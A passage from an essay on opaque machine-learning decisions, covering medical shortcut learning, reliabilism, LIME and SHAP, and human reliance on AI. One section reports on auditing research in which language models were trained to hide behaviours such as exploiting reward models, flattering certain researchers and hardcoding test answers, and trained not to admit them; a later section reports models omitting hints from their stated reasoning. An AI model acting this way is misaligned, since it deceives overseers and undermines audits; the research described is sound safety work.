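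The cropped photographs also produced fewer false alarms than the ones that never had any ink. Perhaps something else around the moles had been misleading the network, or perhaps it did better when the mole filled more of the picture. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Which hospital took the X-ray?

A shortcut can be much harder to see than a violet line. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

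The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two places combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Anyone could get a good score on the combined test without looking at a lung, simply by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Of all the images with pneumonia from these two places, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai. Of those without pneumonia, 79.9% came from the NIH. If ties count as half, the AUC of this ranking is the average of the two shares:

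$$\frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.857.$$

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried the same method on their test images. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, both far below its combined score, which also suggests that it benefited from telling the hospitals apart.

Nobody had told the network which hospital an image came from, but the image contained enough information to identify it. Another network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Many parts of the image helped identify the hospital, so cropping out one corner would probably not have prevented this.

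This showed that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network had used it. The researchers therefore built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. Anyone with the labelled data could have calculated each hospital's pneumonia rate, and the experiment showed the effect of the difference without explaining any of the network's weights.

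Later work on COVID-19 is less reassuring. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from outside the original data. Models trained on images from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such images to contain fewer shortcuts. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers removed the clues they knew about by avoiding comparisons between children and adults, eliminating traces of low-quality image files and cropping the pictures to the lungs. The models still found differences between the sources of the images.

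The researchers could only suggest what those differences were. The sickest patients may have been lying down for their X-rays while others stood, or a COVID-19 ward may have had its own X-ray machine that left a recognisable trace. Of the medical cases, this one best supports the objection, because the researchers knew the inputs and outputs, and knew that something was wrong, but could not say what the models had learned.

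### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems use commercial programs to pick out patients who need extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score from one such program. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, this software affects 70 million patients a year.

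The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients, partly because they had less access to care. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one struggles to get appointments and receives $6,000 of care a year, while the other receives $8,000. A program that predicts both figures perfectly will give the first person lower priority for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

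The model learned what its developers had asked for, but they had chosen the wrong target. A description of the training labels would have been enough to raise that suspicion. To measure the harm, the researchers had to compare the scores with patients' health, but they did not need to know how the program produced them. A short, readable formula would have had the same fault if it predicted cost. Robbins's requirement to know the function works well here, provided someone checks the stated purpose ("find patients who need help") against the quantity the model was trained to predict.

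*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) discusses an older case in which the target also misled people. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could safely send the others home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. But when the researchers trained a second, readable model on the same records, it contained a rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. The rule was true of the records because hospitals put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been disastrous.

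The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody put the network into use. They based the inference on a different model of the same data, without examining the network's internal process. They might never have suspected the pattern without that other model, but once they did, they could also have tested the network directly by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell.

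### Can finer descriptions and outside tests close the gap?

Robbins has a good reply to most of these cases. People described the inputs too vaguely, and they should have specified photographs without ink, from known cameras and clinics. They should also have tested the machines somewhere other than where the training data came from. For any feature that people can name and change, they can compare

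$$f(m, b_1) \quad\text{with}\quad f(m, b_0),$$

and if the outputs differ, the machine responds to that feature. This works on a model that nobody can read.

Someone has to think of a feature before they can test whether the machine uses it. If a photograph could vary in only 20 ways, each either present or absent, there would already be more than a million combinations to test, and no one can list all the ways a real photograph can vary. Researchers could test the effect of surgical ink because they could see it, but those who cropped COVID-19 X-rays to the lungs had run out of visible features to test.

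Testing on outside data avoids this problem, because a drop in performance shows that something is wrong even if nobody can identify it. But such a test can miss a shortcut. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.756 on Zech and colleagues' Indiana images, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The same network's score fell to 0.717 at the NIH. A company that had tested it only in Indiana might have reported that it worked equally well elsewhere.

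Outside data can also contain the same shortcut. If doctors everywhere marked worrying moles in pen, a classifier that relied on ink would do well in every clinic. But it would partly be repeating the doctors' suspicions, making it of little use as a second opinion, and it might fail on patients who photographed their moles at home. A proof that small changes to a photograph do not change its label would not rule out the shortcut, because a pen mark is not a small change.

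Robbins's sixth premise, that people do not need to know how the machine gets from an input to an output, is therefore too strong for machines that are acceptable only because their serious errors are rare. People who use such a machine in a new place need to know enough about what affects its outputs to judge whether the old test results still apply. They can often learn this from the training data and from experiments on the inputs. But this is knowledge of the considerations behind the machine's outputs, so how it reaches them cannot be completely opaque.

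### Looking for behaviour nobody has described

Experiments on inputs are harder with a language model, which can receive and produce almost any text. Researchers have hidden things in such models to test how well people can discover what a model has learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in the way developers reward models, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. In another 2025 experiment, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

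People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They gave it 56 models, covering 14 hidden behaviours. One model favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The team had also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent made up to ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

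| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers that the tool had begun for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools used the model's internal activity. Tools that used it helped with some of the easier models. On the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they made the agent slightly less successful than ordinary chat did. The attempt to make models more honest did worst because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent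 wasted time on them.

Nothing worked well on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate there was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One case shows why access to a model's interior isn't enough. The model criticised AI regulation when a user asked about specific laws. An agent testing it through ordinary chat exposed this in one of 16 attempts. A tool that breaks internal activity into simpler features raised this to eight by directing the agent's attention to regulation. A second tool, which describes the activity in words, raised it to 14, but two of the tools that didn't look inside the model raised it to 15.

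Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just output the answers the tests expected. Its internal features were clearly related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis, though easy to check one. The medical researchers had the same difficulty with ink, asthma and hospital wards.

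These results do not settle how much inspecting a model could help. The researchers deliberately trained the behaviours into the model, and such narrow training may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. They also expect better agents to get more out of the same tools. The three successful methods required more control over the input than most chatbots give users, so an outside auditor may need special access even to study a model as a black box.

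Newer methods may do better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, which requires access to its weights. The researchers first checked whether each of 13 smaller AuditBench models showed its supposed behaviour. To pass, a model had to show it in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all seven. The makers of the other six knew what behaviour they had trained into each model, yet it did not appear reliably in this test, so knowing the training data does not guarantee knowing what a model has learned.

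### How much can researchers read inside a model?

Looking inside a model helps only if people can understand what they find. Søgaard argues that size alone can prevent people from understanding a model, even one built from simple parts. If a program calls a short film review positive because it contains four favourable words and two unfavourable ones, anyone can follow the reasoning. Nobody can keep track of thousands of words on each side.

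Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes its uneven progress. Researchers hoped to find one neuron for each concept but failed. In 2023 they had some success matching combinations of neurons to concepts instead. By 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model were getting different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to text that had nothing to do with religion. For practical work such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

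In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the original hope was closer to the truth. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work important but rejects the conclusion that interpretability is nearly solved, and notes that the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier research. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about the finding but describes the field as "very far from being solved".

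If Cammarata is right, his finding could help with the hardest step so far, thinking of what to test. A neuron in a mole classifier that responded mainly to violet ink would be an obvious warning, even to an auditor who had never thought about ink. But the output depends on many neurons acting together, so the auditor would still have to change the ink and see how the score changed. Inspecting neurons also would not have revealed that the cost of a patient's care is a poor measure of how ill the patient is.

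## Is a good record enough to trust a decision nobody can explain?

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for about fifty years, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London thinks people should likewise judge opaque medical AI by testing whether it works instead of waiting for someone to explain it.

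London also points to treatments that had a good explanation but did harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. Where people know little about causes, as in much of medicine, London would trust careful testing over a plausible theory. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

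Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects to comparing unexplained AI decisions with drugs like lithium, because a drug is not a decision. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain the chemistry but can explain the choice, for instance by saying that lithium has helped patients with similar symptoms. That is true, but a doctor who follows a mole classifier could similarly say that it has usually been right about moles like this one.

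The comparison has a different weakness. A drug trial measures what happens to patients given the drug, whereas an accuracy figure measures only how often a program's answers are right. The Copenhagen program detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, yet showing them its alerts made no significant difference. London's own recommendations largely deal with this problem. He wants trials that compare an AI system with ordinary care and measure results that matter to patients. He would also restrict each system to the task it passed tests on and keep checking its accuracy afterwards, which is similar to Robbins's envelopes.

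### Justification from outside the machine

Computational reliabilism is the fullest theory of why a good record can be enough. It adapts an older idea about knowledge, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, most people trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, contrasts two ways to justify belief in an algorithm's output. In the first, which is internal to the algorithm, someone shows how it got from the data to the output, and the believer has reasons to accept that account. In the second, which is external, the belief is justified because the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. People can establish this without looking inside the algorithm. A lucky run of correct answers would not make an algorithm reliable in this sense.

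Durán lists three types of evidence, which he calls reliability indicators. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy on new data and a history of success with the same methods. The second is the algorithm's connection to established science, including the expertise of the people who built it. The third is scrutiny by other researchers, who debate the results and try to repeat them.

Durán illustrates the need for all three with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, some 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and the network reached an AUC of 0.954, where 1 would be perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two groups of photographs. Durán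 still considers it unreliable, because whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with facial measurements such as the distance between the eyes.

His more successful example is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that an AI system from the company BenevolentAI proposed as a treatment for COVID-19 after searching biomedical data. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The team accepted limits on who should receive it, and further laboratory tests supported the original idea.

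So even reliabilism requires more than a good record. It also depends more on what happens inside the machine than Durán suggests. He can reject the face network because its inputs were faces, and nothing about a face could justify its conclusion. A mole classifier's inputs do contain the right evidence, but dermatology supports its outputs only if the classifier responds to the mole and not to a shortcut such as ink on the skin. Someone has to check which it responds to, though experiments on the inputs may be enough to show this.

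### A record of which cases?

Durán uses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as an example of an algorithm that may be reliable only locally. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. The example is imperfect because the local doctors could have been wrong, and Durán cites reports that IBM's claims were exaggerated.

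The problem affects single patients as well as countries. Suppose a classifier has been right about 95% of moles, and a young man with dark skin has a mole. The classifier might have been right 96% of the time for men, 93% for people under 40 and 80% for people with dark skin. All these figures apply to him, but they can't all be the chance that the classifier is right about his mole. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism, because people can describe the process behind any belief more or less broadly, and each description has a different success rate.

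Using the narrowest description may leave hardly any cases to judge by. If the tests included only three moles like his and the program got all three right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or about 63%. Some knowledge of what the program responds to would help in choosing a description. If it relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, his skin colour matters much more than his sex.

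A record also gives a human reviewer no help in deciding *when* to overrule the machine. With $e$, $c$ and $o$ as before (the machine's error rate, and the shares of wrong and correct answers that the reviewer overturns), the review improves the results only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,o, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{o} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. A 99% accuracy rate gives the reviewer the same reason to accept every answer, so it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. For that, they need evidence about the particular case, such as another test, a second look at the patient, or an explanation of that output.

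### What people do with an accurate machine

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) uses this difficulty to argue against people who think only results matter. Laws and organisations usually leave important decisions to a person who sees the AI's output, so an accurate program improves the results only if that person uses it well.

In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people were asked to spot fake hotel reviews and were paid extra for each correct answer. On their own they were right 55.5% of the time. After they saw the output of a program with 86% accuracy and had a chance to change their answers, their score fell to 53.9%. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their first answer in 72% of disagreements, but that can't fully explain the result. If they had switched at random in the other 28%, and the program had been right in 86% of the cases they saw, their score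 should have risen to about 64%. Either they were more likely to switch when the program was wrong, or the program did worse than usual on these reviews.

People can also rely on a program too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applicants with help from an AI program. Recruiters whose program was 85% accurate did worse than those whose program was 75% accurate, and spent less time on the task. The consulting firm BCG gave 758 of its consultants creative tasks and business problems. On the business problems, which the language model GPT-4 handled poorly, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked without it. Consultants who had a short training session in using the model did even worse.

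These experiments show that a program's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions. Explanations would not necessarily solve the problem, since GPT-4 usually gives plenty of reasons for its answers and the consultants still made mistakes.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in spite of all this, there is no outcome-based argument against it. His proposal is to change what the machine does, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to its output. He gives three examples:

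- A system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run next, without saying whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors then base the diagnosis on test results that they understand.
- In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the same scans independently. If either of them flagged a scan, the woman went for further tests. This found more cancers with less work than the usual two radiologists.
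- A health insurer's program pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without AI help, so a person can give the reasons for every rejection.

This is a sensible way to use an opaque system, but the opacity still affects people. If only the AI flags a scan, nobody can tell the woman why she has to come back, even though later tests will settle whether she has cancer. An insurance customer whose claim doesn't score well enough waits longer, and nobody can say why either. These harms are smaller than a wrong diagnosis or an unexplained rejection, and Buijsman's designs work because they limit the effects of opacity to these smaller harms. Blackman reaches a compatible conclusion in a review of the medical debate, finding a strong case against black boxes that act alone but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

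### Would a readable model do as well?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers can often build a model that people can understand with little or no loss of accuracy. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* distinguishes such interpretable models from "explainable AI", which still uses a black box to make decisions but adds a second, simpler model that approximates it. Rudin points out that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the original, because if it always matched, people could use it instead.

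One of her examples is a three-line rule, produced by a learning procedure, that could replace COMPAS, the program courts use to predict new arrests. The rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defence lawyer could easily object in court that it treats young men differently from young women.

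Later evidence mostly supports Rudin for data in tables with columns such as age, income or blood pressure. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common alternatives on 20 such data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance and readability. The readable models add up a separate curve for each column, so a person can see how much a patient's age contributed to the score. Buijsman also cites several studies that failed to find a clear trade-off. One of them, by Bell and colleagues (2022), also complicates Rudin's claim, because in tests with people on two public-policy problems, the supposedly readable models were not reliably easier to understand than the black boxes.

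Nobody has a three-line rule for interpreting photographs, sound or conversation. Readers couldn't make sense of a curve showing how one pixel affects the result, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. For these tasks, people who insist on a readable model may have to accept a much less accurate one or use none.

### The price of refusing

A study that Microsoft published in October 2026 suggests how high that price could be. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the company's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system, called MAI-DxO, starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before it gives a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

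| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

If the first gap held for real patients, a hospital that refused the system because nobody could explain it would misdiagnose about 47 more of every 100 people with such illnesses, or nearly five more if the gap were only a tenth as large.

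But these were simulated consultations, conducted in writing. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that when a patient's file did not contain an answer, the simulation could make one up. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so some of the answers the study counted as correct may have been wrong. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to specialists, whom the study did not test. Microsoft plans a study with real patients in Boston, which should give a better idea of what would be lost by refusing to rely on unexplained decisions.

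Almost all of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from a language model whose internal workings nobody can read, although the system looks more transparent than a mole classifier because it coordinates several AI agents that discuss the possible diagnoses in words. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the language model GPT-5 got 78.9% of the difficult cases right with only a short instruction, and the coordination added about four percentage points.

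*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that favouring readable systems is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer readable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this gives designers a reason to build readable ones. If a black box could add ten correct diagnoses per 100 patients, but doctors used it for only 30 of them, it would add three. A readable system that could add six per 100 would add almost five if doctors used it for 80.

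This reasoning takes the doctors' preference as fixed. London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and underrate statistical methods. If he is right, a hospital might save more patients by persuading its doctors to accept the stronger system than by buying the weaker one.

### What LIME and SHAP calculate

When a black box is the only good option, developers can add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has given its output. The two best-known methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both work from a model's inputs and outputs, so developers can use them on almost any model.

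LIME explains one output at a time. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for example without the headache or without the sneezing, and runs the model on each. It then looks for a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum, that imitates the black box $f$ on those copies by making

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the real patient. The largest weights in $g$ become the explanation. In Durán's version of this example, sneezing and headache count in favour of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

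SHAP uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a loan model scores applicants from 0 to 1, with an average score of 0.4. For one applicant, knowing only that her income is high raises the score to 0.6, knowing only that she has no debts raises it to 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. SHAP calculates how much of the increase from 0.4 to 0.9 is due to her income.

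The answer depends on the order. If the income comes first, it adds 0.2, and the lack of debts then adds 0.3. If the lack of debts comes first, it adds 0.1, and the income then adds 0.4. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \frac{0.2+0.4}{2} = 0.3, \qquad \phi_{\text{no debts}} = \frac{0.3+0.1}{2} = 0.2.$$

The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between her score and the average. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ combinations, more than a billion for 30 features, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. The programmer also has to choose how to represent "not knowing" her income. A common choice is to fill in other applicants' incomes, but this can produce impossible combinations, such as a pensioner aged 19.

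Even an exact Shapley value leaves out things the applicant may want to know. Suppose a second loan model has the same average, but a high income alone gives a score of 0.7, a lack of debts alone gives 0.6, and both together give 0.9. Income adds 0.3 and the lack of debts adds 0.2, whichever is counted first, so SHAP gives this applicant the same explanation as before. But if the bank approves scores of 0.65 or more, it would lend to someone with a high income and average debts only under the second model.

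### Can anyone check the translation?

Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that people can't judge whether a post-hoc explanation accurately translates a model's reasoning. The patterns in a learned model often have no name in any human language, so an explanation has to translate them into words such as "income" or "irregular border". People would have to understand the original reasoning to grade that translation, just as they would have to know German to tell whether "have a nice day" is a good translation of a German sentence.

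The comparison is helpful, but people can test a translation without knowing the language. If someone translates a sign as "this door is locked", anyone can try the door. Similarly, if LIME attributes a diagnosis to a headache, a developer can remove the headache from the record and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers can also build a model around a known rule and check whether the method recovers it. Robbins describes these methods as one opaque process on top of another, but the Shapley calculation above is not opaque. Buijsman makes a similar point in reply to Durán and Karin Jongsma, who argue that every explanation tool would need another tool to explain it. A method can correctly describe part of a model's behaviour without making the whole model transparent.

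Robbins is more convincing when he asks what an explanation is for. He divides AI outputs into those people can verify and those they cannot. A person can look at a picture to see whether it contains a cat, and a biopsy can establish whether a mole is malignant. In a game like chess, the result shows whether a strange move was good. But nobody can verify that a program has found the best candidate for a job, because even if the new employee does well, someone else might have done better.

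He concludes that explanations have no ethical value in either group. For verifiable outputs they are unnecessary, because the biopsy gives the doctor all the control an explanation could. For the others, people need to judge the considerations themselves, and an explanation that only roughly translates them could hide an unacceptable one, such as a combination of features that stands in for race. He does think explanations can help researchers, who might learn of an unknown sign of skin cancer and then test it.

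The argument that people can verify an opaque system's outputs overlooks the cases in which nobody checks. A doctor orders a biopsy when a classifier labels a growth malignant but may send the patient home when the label is benign, so biopsies catch the false alarms and miss the most dangerous errors. Similarly, a bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans but never learns whether the people it refused would have done so. Being able to verify outputs gives little protection if people check only one kind of result. An explanation might at least help them choose which of the other cases to check.

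### Do explanations improve decisions?

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make doctors more accurate when they work with AI. Researchers have tested this claim, and the results so far are mostly disappointing.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians worked from written descriptions and chest X-rays, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Each then saw some predictions from a normal model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, tend to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. The researchers randomly assigned half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted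 areas on the X-ray.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost because of the biased model, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The trial therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, though it does rule out that highlighting the X-rays would have recovered all 11 points. The clinicians were also judging written cases in an online survey, and they might have looked more carefully or been more rushed with a real patient.

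Other experiments have had similar results. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for patients with sepsis. An AI recommendation influenced their choices, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to whether their prescriptions changed. Robbins cites a 2024 study in which SHAP explanations confused people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning, and did not improve their classifications.

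Buijsman, however, thinks such trials reveal little about what real understanding would achieve. People who receive these explanations are often no better at predicting what the model will do next, so he thinks the explanations have failed to produce understanding. This is a reasonable defence of explanation in general, but it doesn't help a hospital choose among the products on sale.

A few newer studies were more encouraging. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI when they made the answer easier to check. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot whose accuracy later dropped. Those who had seen only its answers kept relying on it as much as before, and the ones who had relied on it most did worst. People who also saw explanations relied on it less from the start.

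Explanations probably help most when they direct people to evidence they can judge for themselves, which doesn't require describing how the model works. A worked solution to a puzzle lets the reader find the wrong step, and the Danish case workers could likewise check the page for a signature. A highlighted patch on an X-ray helps less, because the doctor still has to decide whether the patch is a sign of pneumonia.

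### Are people any easier to explain?

Human decisions also come from a network nobody can read, the brain. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, warn that some proposed rules would hold AI to a higher standard than people can meet. A judge explains a sentence in terms of beliefs and aims, and nobody demands an account of the judge's neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should be explained in the same terms.

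People sometimes explain their own decisions inaccurately. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. They noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. In the other trials they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

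The people in that experiment made quick choices with nothing at stake, and a doctor who has thought about a patient for an hour may know their own reasons better. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that a sincere explanation must be accurate.

Language models can now give reasons for their answers, and researchers have tested whether these reasons match what produced the answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer, so the amount of detail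 in an explanation did not show that it was complete.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the activity inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. They report that one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation justified the answer, because the method is correct, but it did not describe what the model had done.

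Written reasoning can still be useful. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning generally detected misbehaviour better than one that saw only its actions and final answers. Companies have since replaced the models used in all these tests, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones, but the method should remain useful. A machine is easier to investigate than a person in one respect, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a judge.

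Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that AI is better compared with specialists than with ordinary people. A patient could follow a surgeon's full reasoning only after years of training, yet deferring to the surgeon is still sensible and ethical. Ross suggests that people ask for transparency mainly as a sign that they can trust someone, and that other signs may work equally well. But a surgeon's reasoning is opaque only to outsiders, and patients have grounds for trust partly because another surgeon can question it. An expert who reviews an opaque model's decision may know as little about the reasons for it as the patient does.

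Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, openly defend a double standard. They argue that some decisions, including those of automated vehicles, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason to agree is that every copy of a model makes the same mistake, whereas one doctor's mistaken idea about asthma may not be shared by other doctors. People also have a fair idea of how other people go wrong, for example through tiredness or wishful thinking, but they had no reason to expect a classifier to mistake a toy animal for a signed document.

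Uwe Peters gives a subtler reason in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022). People who explain a decision tend to act afterwards in ways that fit the explanation. A loan officer who tells an applicant that the problem was her debts will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way. Even if the debts weren't the real cause the first time, the explanation can become true of later decisions. A SHAP value puts no such pressure on the model. If it attributes a refusal to debts and the applicant pays them off, the model may refuse her again for some other reason. A bank could restore the connection between explanations and later decisions by adopting a readable rule, or by promising to approve anyone who fixes the problem it named.

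## What is a person owed when a machine decides about them?

Maria applies to a bank for a loan of $10,000. The bank uses an opaque model to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, and it has published everything on Robbins's list. The training data are 400,000 earlier loans. The only input is a form with 60 questions, and the output is a probability of repayment. The bank has also tested the model on loans from a period when it lent more freely. Of every 100 borrowers with a score of 0.87, about 87 repaid.

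On a loan of this size, the bank earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on average if not. It breaks even when the probability of repayment, $p$, satisfies

$$1{,}000\,p = 9{,}000\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.9.$$

Maria's score is 0.87. The bank would lose an average of $300 on each loan to applicants with her score, so it turns her down.

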